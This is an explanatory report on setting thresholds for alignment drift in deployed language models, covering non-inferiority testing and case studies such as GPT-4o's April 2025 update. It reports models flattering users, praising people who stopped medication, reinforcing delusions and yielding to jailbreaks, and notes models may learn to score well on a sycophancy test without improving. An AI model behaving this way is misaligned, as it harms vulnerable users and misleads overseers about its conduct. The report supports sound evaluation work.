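# Setting acceptable thresholds for alignment drift in deployed AI systems

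## What alignment drift is and what a tolerance must specify

Alignment drift is a change over time in how closely an AI system's behaviour matches the standard it should meet. This standard, called the target, may be a company's written specification for its chatbot or a law against discrimination. Most of the systems in question run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical values called weights. Developers test a model before they release it, but the system people use some months later is seldom exactly the one that was tested. The tolerance is the amount of drift that someone has agreed to accept before anyone must act.

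Alignment drift is a change in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down, measured against a target. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) calls a change in these tendencies disposition drift. Drift also has older meanings in machine learning, which *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) sets out. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and right answers, as when spammers change their wording and last year's filter stops catching them. Model drift is any worsening or change in a model's behaviour, whatever the cause.

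An assistant that gets worse at arithmetic has lost accuracy, but that alone is not alignment drift. Some losses of accuracy also break any sensible target, as when a medical assistant starts to give wrong doses, so whoever writes the target has to say which mistakes count.

A model can also be misaligned from the start. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models act as a venture fund. Each model read a start-up pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. Graduates of elite universities got more money in all 16 runs, which covered models from five providers, so drift did not create the preference. Drift is the change in the preference's size over time. Facchini queried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 under the same dated name and with identical prompts in September 2025 and September 2026. The premium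 for elite graduates fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, though the fall held up only under the weaker of two statistical tests. Facchini takes no view on whether the premium is unfair. If it is, a limit on drift alone would have left the original 0.47 in place.

### How a deployed system changes

The most obvious way a deployed system drifts is that the provider puts new weights behind an old name. In October 2026, Google began answering requests for gemini-3.7-flash with that model's successor. Facchini calls this "product drift" and uses "version drift" for changes in how a provider delivers the same model. Outsiders often cannot tell which has happened. In the GPT-4.1 case, Facchini could establish only that requests for that name returned something different.

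Customers change models too, by fine-tuning them (training them further) on their own examples. Kaplan cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned on unrelated questions, and work by Qi and colleagues in which harmless training data weakened a model's safety training.

Other changes leave the weights alone. An operator can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X after an update made it "deviate from its intended behavior", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that xAI, Grok's developer, blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not the language model. An operator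 can also change how much step-by-step reasoning the model does before it answers. Anthropic lowered that setting in its coding assistant in March 2026 and restored it a month later, after users complained, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The change reduced the assistant's quality, not its alignment, but Kaplan warns that operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a model that passed its safety tests with reasoning on may be deployed with it off.

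The software that runs a model can also change its behavior. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces degraded answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers and, in the worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

A long conversation, or memory carried over between conversations, can shift a system's behaviour even when the operator changes nothing. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) offers a conceptual framework for this process, in which the system's replies gradually depend less on the current message and more on the accumulated history. Users may find the system more helpful and familiar as this happens, so their complaints are an unreliable way to detect drift.

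Finally, the users can change while the model stays the same. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One practitioner pointed out that the stakes depend on whether the users are, say, children or doctors. The same sentence about a drug dose can be fine for a doctor and dangerous for a twelve-year-old. A company that tests for drift only when the weights change will miss most of the cases above.

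### The six parts of a tolerance

The practitioners Rao and colleagues heard from asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, called for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and said it was unclear what anyone planned to do if they found an anomaly. These are all gaps in what a usable tolerance specifies: a behaviour, a metric, a reference, a number, a time window and an action. Suppose a household appliance shop runs a customer-service assistant and worries that it will give unsafe repair advice. The shop's tolerance might read as follows.

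1. The behaviour is any reply that tells a customer to do something the appliance's safety manual forbids, such as opening the casing of a microwave oven.
2. The metric is the failure rate, the share of replies that show this behaviour, on a fixed set of 2,000 customer questions. A judge model (an AI model that scores another model's responses) marks the replies, and staff check a sample of its marks.
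3. The reference is the version the shop approved in January, along with its stored answers to the same questions.
4. The number is a failure rate no more than 1 percentage point above the January version's, and never above 3%.
5. The time window is one full run of the test, before every planned change and otherwise once a month.
6. The action, after a breach, is to go back to the January version within a day. If the breach persists, repair questions go to human staff.

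The time window can decide whether an alarm goes off. Anthropic's misrouting bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began and 16% in its worst hour. A 10% limit would have caught the bug if the rate were measured hourly, but could well have missed it if the rate were averaged over a month.

The reference and the action both assume that the old version still exists. A company that rents its model from a provider cannot count on that. Facchini audited four models in September 2025. Within a year, the providers had retired two and withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used to reach it. Facchini found notice periods of zero to six months in providers' documents. If the January model were gone, the shop could still use stored answers to measure drift, but it could not return to that model.

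### Relative and absolute limits

The shop's number contains two limits. A relative limit caps how much worse the system may get than its reference version. An absolute limit caps the failure rate itself, whatever the earlier version did. The two can disagree, and a study by Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, supplies real figures on which they do. Professional red teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave, wrote 726 prompts asking for harmful content. Ford and colleagues put the same prompts to four models and later to their successors, and human raters judged the answers. Suppose a buyer had set a relative limit of 5 points and an absolute limit of 30%:

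| Models | Earlier rate of successful attacks | Later rate | Within 5 points of the earlier model? | Below 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, then 4.5 | 9% | 19% | no | yes |
| Pixtral 12B, then Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | yes | no |
| Qwen VL Plus, then Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | yes | no |

Every pair passes one limit and fails the other. The figures come from deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use. The first round had 17 raters and the second had 12, so some of the change between rounds may come from the different raters. Another passage in the paper gives much lower starting rates for GPT-4o and Claude, which would make their rises larger.

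A relative limit protects what users have come to rely on, but it accepts any faults the reference version already has. Pixtral Large would pass with more than half of the attacks succeeding. An absolute limit addresses the amount of harm directly, but it lets a good system decay as far as the ceiling, so the attack success rate for Claude could double without a breach. Setting both limits seems sensible. Even then, if each approved version becomes the reference for the next, a series of small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

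Drift can also be an improvement, as it was for Pixtral and Qwen. A tolerance normally restricts movement in one direction only, but an improvement still requires a decision about whether to update the reference. If the failure rate of the shop's assistant falls from 2% to 1% and the January version stays as the reference, the next update can raise the rate to 3% and still pass. Which direction counts as better also depends on the target. Ford and colleagues found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones. A company whose target also forbids needless refusals might count part of that change as a gain. Where people dispute the target, as they do with political neutrality, they will also disagree about whether the drift is an improvement.

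### False alarms and misses

A test gives an estimate of the failure rate. If the shop's assistant fails on 40 of 2,000 questions, the estimate is 2%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 2.6%. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Nicholson repeatedly sent identical prompts to a small OpenAI model with its randomness setting at zero, and the number of distinct answers still averaged 24% of the number of runs. At a more usual setting, nearly every run gave a new answer. These figures count any change of wording, so they overstate changes of meaning. Two tests of an unchanged system will therefore differ a little, by an amount called the noise floor.

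Kaplan gives the example of a study that reports a rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9%. If each figure is based on 1,000 responses, this apparent doubling is an increase from 4 failures to 9, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.2.

A test can give a false alarm, by signaling a worsening that has not happened, or a miss, by failing to detect one that has. For a given number of questions, requiring stronger evidence before reporting a worsening means fewer false alarms and more misses. More questions can reduce both. Because a test that detects no worsening may have missed one, a careful report of that result will give the smallest change the test would probably have caught (the minimum detectable drift) or the range within which any undetected change must lie (the equivalence bound).

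### The non-inferiority test

Drug regulators met this problem long before AI developers did. When an effective treatment already exists, giving some patients a placebo may be unethical, so a trial compares the new drug with the old one and asks whether it is worse by more than an acceptable amount. The method appears in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The acceptable amount is the margin, M, which the investigators must fix before they see the data. For failure rates, the null hypothesis (the claim that stands until the data overturn it) and its alternative are:

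H₀: new failure rate − old failure rate ≥ M

H₁: new failure rate − old failure rate < M

The tester accepts the change only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies below M. When each version answers n questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the observed old and new rates, a standard approximation puts that upper end at

(p₂ − p₁) + 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

Suppose an update takes the shop's assistant from a 2.0% failure rate to 2.4%, and the margin is the 1 point in its tolerance. The verdict depends on how many questions the shop asked:

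| Questions per version | Failures, old and new | 95% interval for the difference, in points | Statistically significant difference? | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40 and 48 | −0.5 to +1.3 | no | no |
| 8,000 | 160 and 192 | −0.05 to +0.85 | no | yes |
| 20,000 | 400 and 480 | +0.1 to +0.7 | yes | yes |

In the top row, the data are compatible with a rise of 1.3 points, which is more than the shop agreed to accept. People commonly make the mistake of releasing the update anyway, because they take a difference that is not significant to mean that nothing has changed. In the bottom row, the update is demonstrably worse but passes because it is worse by less than the margin. The FDA guidance illustrates both outcomes for drugs.

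It is a mistake to release an update just because a test hasn't detected harm. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated an update that was slightly worse than the tolerance allowed in one of 32 categories of work, with 512 test examples in each. A rule that released the update unless it detected harm let it through in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test let it through in 2.6%. Any test would have struggled to detect such a small violation, but the rule also does badly with large ones. In another of their calculations, the true loss is four times the tolerance, and the rule still releases the update 56% of the time when the test is noisy. The rule therefore makes release easier for a company that tests less carefully.

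Facchini's audit of GPT-4.1 shows the same trap in real data. It tracked nine effects of a founder's background on the model's investments. Under the stricter test, none of the nine individually changed significantly in a year. Yet Facchini could confirm only five as staying within 0.2 standard deviations of their old values, and none as staying within 0.1. A joint test found that the nine effects taken together had changed.

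Non-inferiority testing rejects good updates when there is too little data. In experiments on a public dataset of digits, Zhang and colleagues ended up keeping the old model every time, even when the new one was more accurate on average. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing their answers pair by pair usually narrows the interval, and so does asking more questions.

The test also doesn't help if its questions cannot expose the fault. The FDA guidance describes the same problem with drugs, where two treatments can look alike because both work or because neither does. In April 2026, after several weeks of testing had shown no regression, Anthropic added a line to its coding assistant's system prompt that capped the length of replies. A broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one evaluation, which a larger sample of the original questions might never have found.

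To set the margin for a drug, the FDA starts from the old treatment's measured benefit over placebo. That benefit is the largest margin possible, and the FDA usually allows only part of it. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, asks for both clinical and statistical justification and offers no rule that covers every case. An AI system's rate of unsafe advice has no placebo to measure against, and the FDA guidance expressly does not cover drug safety. The shop can use the test from medicine, but it will have to find another basis for its margin of 1 percentage point.

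## ChatGPT in 2023: the same product name, different behaviour

In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early comparison of a commercial chatbot with its own past versions. They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both models are long obsolete, but the study is still worth knowing, partly because so many people misread it.

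People using ChatGPT saw only the product name. OpenAI also offered dated copies of each model through its API, the interface by which other software sends requests to a model, and these copies made the comparison possible. Chen and colleagues kept the randomness setting low, at 0.1, and left the system prompt at its default. Their main results, from the later version of the paper, were these:

| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March and June | GPT-3.5, March and June |
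|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 1,000 | 84.0%, 51.1% | 49.6%, 76.2% |
| Counts "happy numbers" (defined by a digit rule) correctly | 500 | 83.6%, 35.2% | 30.6%, 48.2% |
| Answers a sensitive question directly | 100 | 21%, 5% | 2%, 8% |
| Answers it when a jailbreak is added | 100 | 78%, 31% | 100%, 96% |
| Writes code that passes tests as delivered | 50 | 52%, 10% | 22%, 2% |
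| Writes code that passes once extra text is removed | 50 | 52%, 70% | 46%, 48% |

GPT-4 also fell from 86.6% to 82.4% on a US medical licensing exam, while both models gained about 2 points on 467 visual puzzles. Zou, a co-author, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

Only some of these tasks bear on alignment, including the sensitive questions, which the models were not supposed to answer directly. GPT-4 answered fewer of them directly, and it also became harder to trick with the jailbreak, a prompt asking it to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-3.5's rise from 2 direct answers to 8 is small enough to be chance. GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. A company whose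 target includes explaining refusals would count that as a loss, but the share of direct answers doesn't measure it.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 1,506 opinion questions from public polls. The share it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1% in the June version, which in one example replied that it had no personal opinions. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the chatbot is meant to withhold opinions or to pick an option when told to.

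### The prime-number test

The first version of the paper had only four tasks. The one that got the most attention was a number test consisting of 500 primes and no composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4's score on it fell by 95.2 points, and that figure circulated widely enough that the blogger tercmd wrote a rebuttal titled *GPT-4 Isn’t 95.2% Worse Now*.

The main objection came in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* by two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023). If every number tested is prime, a model that always says "prime" gets full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They argued that neither version could do the task and that the update had only changed the default guess.

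Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own, and the fall in accuracy shrank from 95 points to 33. The paper's error counts imply that the June version of GPT-4 got 2.4% of the primes and 99.8% of the composites right. If the March version got 97.6% of the primes right, as the original drop implies, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, which would mean that GPT-4 had improved on composites.

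That 70% looks inconsistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that the March version nearly always guessed "prime", probably because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't rely on shortcuts such as checking the last digit. About 95% of the composites in the range have such a factor. Chen and colleagues sampled composites at random, so most of theirs were easy, and they report that the March version correctly handled numbers divisible by 2 or 5. The same two models therefore show a collapse, a moderate decline or hardly any difference, depending on which numbers are tested.

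### Behaviour and ability

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what a model can do from what it does in reply to a particular prompt. Models acquire their abilities mainly in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheaper and more frequent, and it can bring out or suppress an ability. An update may therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal while leaving its abilities roughly the same.

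Chen and colleagues' data fit this account fairly well. Their prompt told the model to think step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, with replies averaging 638 characters, but in June it just answered yes or no, and the average fell to 3.9 characters. The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version's (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it). Most of the decline on this test therefore came from the model no longer working through the problem step by step.

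Still, Narayanan and Kapoor showed only that there was no evidence of lost ability. Their argument that the ability survived rests on how developers train models, and their post doesn't include a prompt that got the June version to show its steps again. They also doubted that the March version's steps were genuine, since it would list the possible factors and say that none divided the number, without doing the divisions. Chen and colleagues later checked eight of the March version's answers by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. In another answer, it wrongly stated that 4,323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder.

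In the coding task, Chen and colleagues asked for code only and sent the replies to LeetCode, a website that tests programs automatically. In June GPT-4 began putting triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly on a web page, and the site rejected it. With the extra text removed, the pass rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. There were only 50 problems, and the 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to +37 points, so June's code may not have been better, but nothing suggests it was much worse.

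Formatting can also make an update look like a bigger improvement than it is. GPT-4's score on a question-answering program that searched Wikipedia rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% after the update. The March score was low partly because the model sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the program couldn't read.

The right metric depends on who is using the model. A company that feeds the code straight into other software has lost 42 points of working output, while a programmer who copies it from a chat window has lost nothing. If each set a margin of 5 points, the company would have to reject the June update and the programmer could accept it, even by the non-inferiority test. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concede that products built on the API might break, and that it is little comfort to their users that the model still has the ability.

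Whoever sets a threshold has to choose the metric before the number, starting from the harm they want to prevent. In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor listed construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, among the hard problems of evaluating language models. In another of their tests, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. In June it still put the answer in brackets, but it capitalised the first letter. With a tolerance on "instruction following" measured this way, that capital letter would have registered as an almost total failure.

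The talk also covered prompt sensitivity, the risk that a result depends more on the wording of a question than on the model. In Nicholson's repeated runs, small rewordings raised the share of distinct answers from 24% to 57%. A drift test should therefore use the same several wordings of each question for every model version.

### How often an unchanged version disagrees with itself

Chen and colleagues also put the opinion questions to each version of GPT-3.5 twice, a check that many drift studies leave out. The March version changed its answer on 2.8% of them and the June version on 7.0%. Kaplan calls these figures the closest published counterpart of a null test, in which a tester compares a model with itself and should find no difference beyond noise. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed, far more than either rerun would explain, so most of the change reflected a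 real difference between the versions.

Suppose a company had ruled that an update could change at most 5% of the answers to this survey. The June version would have exceeded that limit without any update, so the company would have investigated a model change that never happened. After a few such false alarms, it would probably have stopped investigating.

Adding questions to the survey would only have measured the 7% more precisely. A longer test helps more with a limit on the overall failure rate, because answers that flip from good to bad tend to cancel those that flip the other way, and the remaining noise shrinks with more questions. A limit on the share of changed answers has to be above the noise floor, and the company has to measure that floor again for each version, since here it more than doubled in three months.

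Chen and colleagues give no such figures for GPT-4 or for the other tasks, which makes some of their results hard to interpret. Between March and June, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers on the medical exam changed, though its accuracy fell by only about 4 points. The June version evidently corrected some old errors and made new ones, but it is unknown how many of the changed answers would also have changed if the researchers had asked the March version again. Kaplan later carried out the fuller set of repeated runs needed to separate the model's randomness from the scorer's mistakes.

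The study set no limit on drift. Its advice was that companies relying on these models should run similar checks on their own applications.

### Later measurements from outside

Outside researchers have since extended this kind of comparison to moral values and to conversations about delusions. Kaplan cites Naser (2026), who traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) tested six platforms with short moral scenarios and found stable profiles, with a few exceptions. A broader audit, *The Moving Target*, followed four families of open models through three generations each. Across 180 evaluations, scores on five trust-related benchmarks changed between neighbouring generations by much more than a no-drift comparison predicted. The new editions in such studies usually have new names,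 which at least gives customers a reason to test again.

ChatGPT-5 changed with no such warning. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to users who are sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They had another language model, Kimi K2, play a trusting user in 20-turn conversations. These began with one of 14 opening messages, including one from someone who had slept for two hours and believed the building's lifts were responding to their thoughts. Graders marked four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3.

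Kirgis and colleagues tested gpt-5-chat-latest through the API in early October 2025. According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. They compared the results with mid-August results for the same 14 openings from SpiralBench, the public benchmark on which they had based their method. GPT-5 was the judge model for both dates. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one in August, but this had reversed by October, with a margin of the same order. The human graders, who scored only the October run, found a smaller gap, with 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful.

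The test itself probably didn't change much between the two dates. GPT-4o, tested through its own API name on both dates, behaved almost the same each time, and a change in the simulated user or the judge would probably have affected both models. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" because a company can change a product the day after someone tests it. GPT-4o's stability over the same two months suggests that this conclusion is too strong. A test result can remain valid for months, but an outsider can only find out whether it still holds by repeating the test.

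This study has no null test either. Each model had only 14 conversations in each setting, and the standard error of ChatGPT-5's harmful score was 0.65. If a later run of the same size were compared by its average alone, the harmful score would have to rise from 1.95 to about 4.5 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is enough to detect a reversal but not a gradual worsening. Scores for some individual behaviours are even noisier. The two human graders' scores for harmful advice had a correlation of just 0.09, so whether a model exceeded a limit on that behaviour would depend mostly on who graded it.

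Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants copy the conversations by hand into the ChatGPT website, where most people use the product. GPT-4o's harmful score was 7.40 on the website and 12.70 through the API, and it suggested outside help about 40 times as often on the website. ChatGPT-5's harmful score was slightly higher on the website, at 2.26 compared with 1.95 through the API. No fixed correction would convert API results into website results, so anyone setting a tolerance has to specify the interface as well as the model.

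On the website, ChatGPT-5's harmful score was less than a third of GPT-4o's, so it would have passed any relative limit based on GPT-4o. It still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn, which an absolute limit might well have ruled out. The two models suggested outside help about equally often (0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for ChatGPT-5), so a limit on the average would not distinguish between them. But GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on.

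## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a harmful change that passed its tests

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. A small group of users had tried it beforehand and liked it. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it, because the model had become so agreeable that it praised people for dangerous decisions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which covers flattery, needless agreement and abandoning a correct answer when a user objects.

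OpenAI published its explanation in two parts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Later that year, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and put the best few through an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it did too much to prolong conversations and praised users too lavishly. OpenAI released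 it anyway, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced an improvement in "both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Another asked about their IQ in misspelled English and got an estimate of 130 to 145 (VentureBeat, 2025). Other replies were more alarming. In *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, Gerken describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and got the answer "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". A commentary account on X posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because the family was sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated them on their strength and courage.

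Some people wrote these messages to provoke the model, so the screenshots don't show how often it behaved this way in ordinary use. But with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, even a rare failure would have reached many of them.

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, GG, which took about 24 hours. GG dated from late March and was itself off target as a reference version. Altman had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding.

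### How user approval outweighed the other signals

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the process makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Among other things, OpenAI's signals measure whether an answer is correct, safe, liked by users, and consistent with the Model Spec, the company's written specification for how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

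An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a user presents a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a candid reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the user-feedback signal scores them at 0.3 and 0.9. If feedback carries 10% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.75 to 0.54. At 25% it still scores higher, by 0.68 to 0.60. At 40% the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.60, and training starts to favor flattery. Two changes that each raised the weight of feedback by 15 percentage points from 10% would look harmless if engineers tested them one at a time. OpenAI similarly reported that each change had looked beneficial individually.

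User feedback probably explains the April jump in flattery better than it explains flattery in general. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages of three small open models, using three benchmarks. Before any training on people's preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. OpenAI's models and methods differ from these, but GPT-4o was also flattering before the April update added the user feedback signal. A developer who only removed that signal should still expect some sycophancy.

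### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on stored questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users who want help doing harm. A model can also do harm by agreeing with a user who has no bad intent, such as someone who announces that they have stopped their medication.

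The A/B test was misleading. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. Because OpenAI had also used the thumbs ratings as a training signal, the sycophancy that training had exaggerated improved the update's test results.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments suggesting that such a test will tend to favour flattery. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model were about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

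An average over users can also hide harm to a few of them. After releasing GPT-5 that August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and their ratings would barely change the average, even if they objected to the flattery.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had a section against sycophancy. So OpenAI had a target, but no deployment test measured how far a model departed from it, and without a metric OpenAI could not set a limit on that departure. Such tests were feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler also asked what a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. Without a limit agreed in advance, the result might have changed little, because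 managers would have had to weigh a worse sycophancy score against better maths scores and more daily users.

### A veto based on judgment

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. More significantly, it committed to treating issues such as deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch. Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could be enough to stop a release, even if the A/B results were good.

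People can notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure. In April, the expert testers were the only part of the review that found a problem. A new sycophancy test will help catch the next sycophantic update, but it may not detect a model that has become, say, manipulative in an unfamiliar way.

But one correct warning doesn't show how reliable the testers are. OpenAI doesn't mention how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose 5 updates in 100 are harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. They would object to 4 harmful updates and 19 harmless ones. A company might accept that, since delaying an update usually does less damage than releasing a harmful one. It would struggle to measure the real rates, though. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and at that pace 100 updates would take 20 years.

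Such a veto is also hard to audit. OpenAI says testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. An outsider can't tell which account is right without the written record.

"Slightly off" is also a hard standard to apply consistently. Two testers may mean different things by it, and the same tester may be more lenient when a launch matters more. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. People in a release meeting can argue for a target like that more easily than for a feeling about tone.

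A veto would be easier to defend if testers recorded their verdicts before seeing the A/B results, and if anyone who overruled them had to give written reasons. An objection could also trigger a specific test. In April, for example, OpenAI could have given HH and GG a few hundred messages containing bad plans or false beliefs and compared the replies. OpenAI did cite alignment tests when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026.

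### Measuring flattery since then

OpenAI had a sycophancy test by August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better: 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common in the main model than in GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are large improvements, but the sycophancy section doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 75% fall could be from 40% of replies to 10% or from 4% to 1%. The section also gives no pass mark. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the models may partly have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic.

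Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people. They measured how often replies endorsed something the user had done or proposed, counting only replies that took a clear position. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models "48% more". This could mean 58%, if the increase is relative, or 87%, if it is in percentage points. The labels on the paper's chart suggest percentage points, but a regulator who copied the metric would need to specify which it meant.

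The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. In one case, highlighted by The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The human endorsement rate in this set is 0% only because the researchers selected disputes with that verdict, so it can't be used to estimate how often people flatter one another.

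A more recent study, by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini three different system prompts and compared the results with its default behaviour:

| Version | Validates the user | Sides with both parties to the same dispute | Praises work more if the user likes it | Correct after repeated challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 50% | 19% | 65% | 82% |
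| Default | 78% | 25% | 95% | 60% |
| Told to be supportive | 94% | 41% | 92% | 45% |
| Told to agree | 94% | 63% | 90% | 9% |

All four versions scored 53% or 54% on general-knowledge questions without pressure from a user, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the difference. The sycophancy measures also give conflicting results. The last two versions would be identical under a limit on validation, while the default would rank worst of the four under a limit on extra praise.

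Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of the versions. Participants rated the accuracy-first version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and their ratings of the default and the version told to agree did not differ significantly. A company choosing between those two by satisfaction alone would have had little reason to reject the one that abandoned nearly all its correct answers. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small preference. It also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower for its manner as well as for disagreeing.

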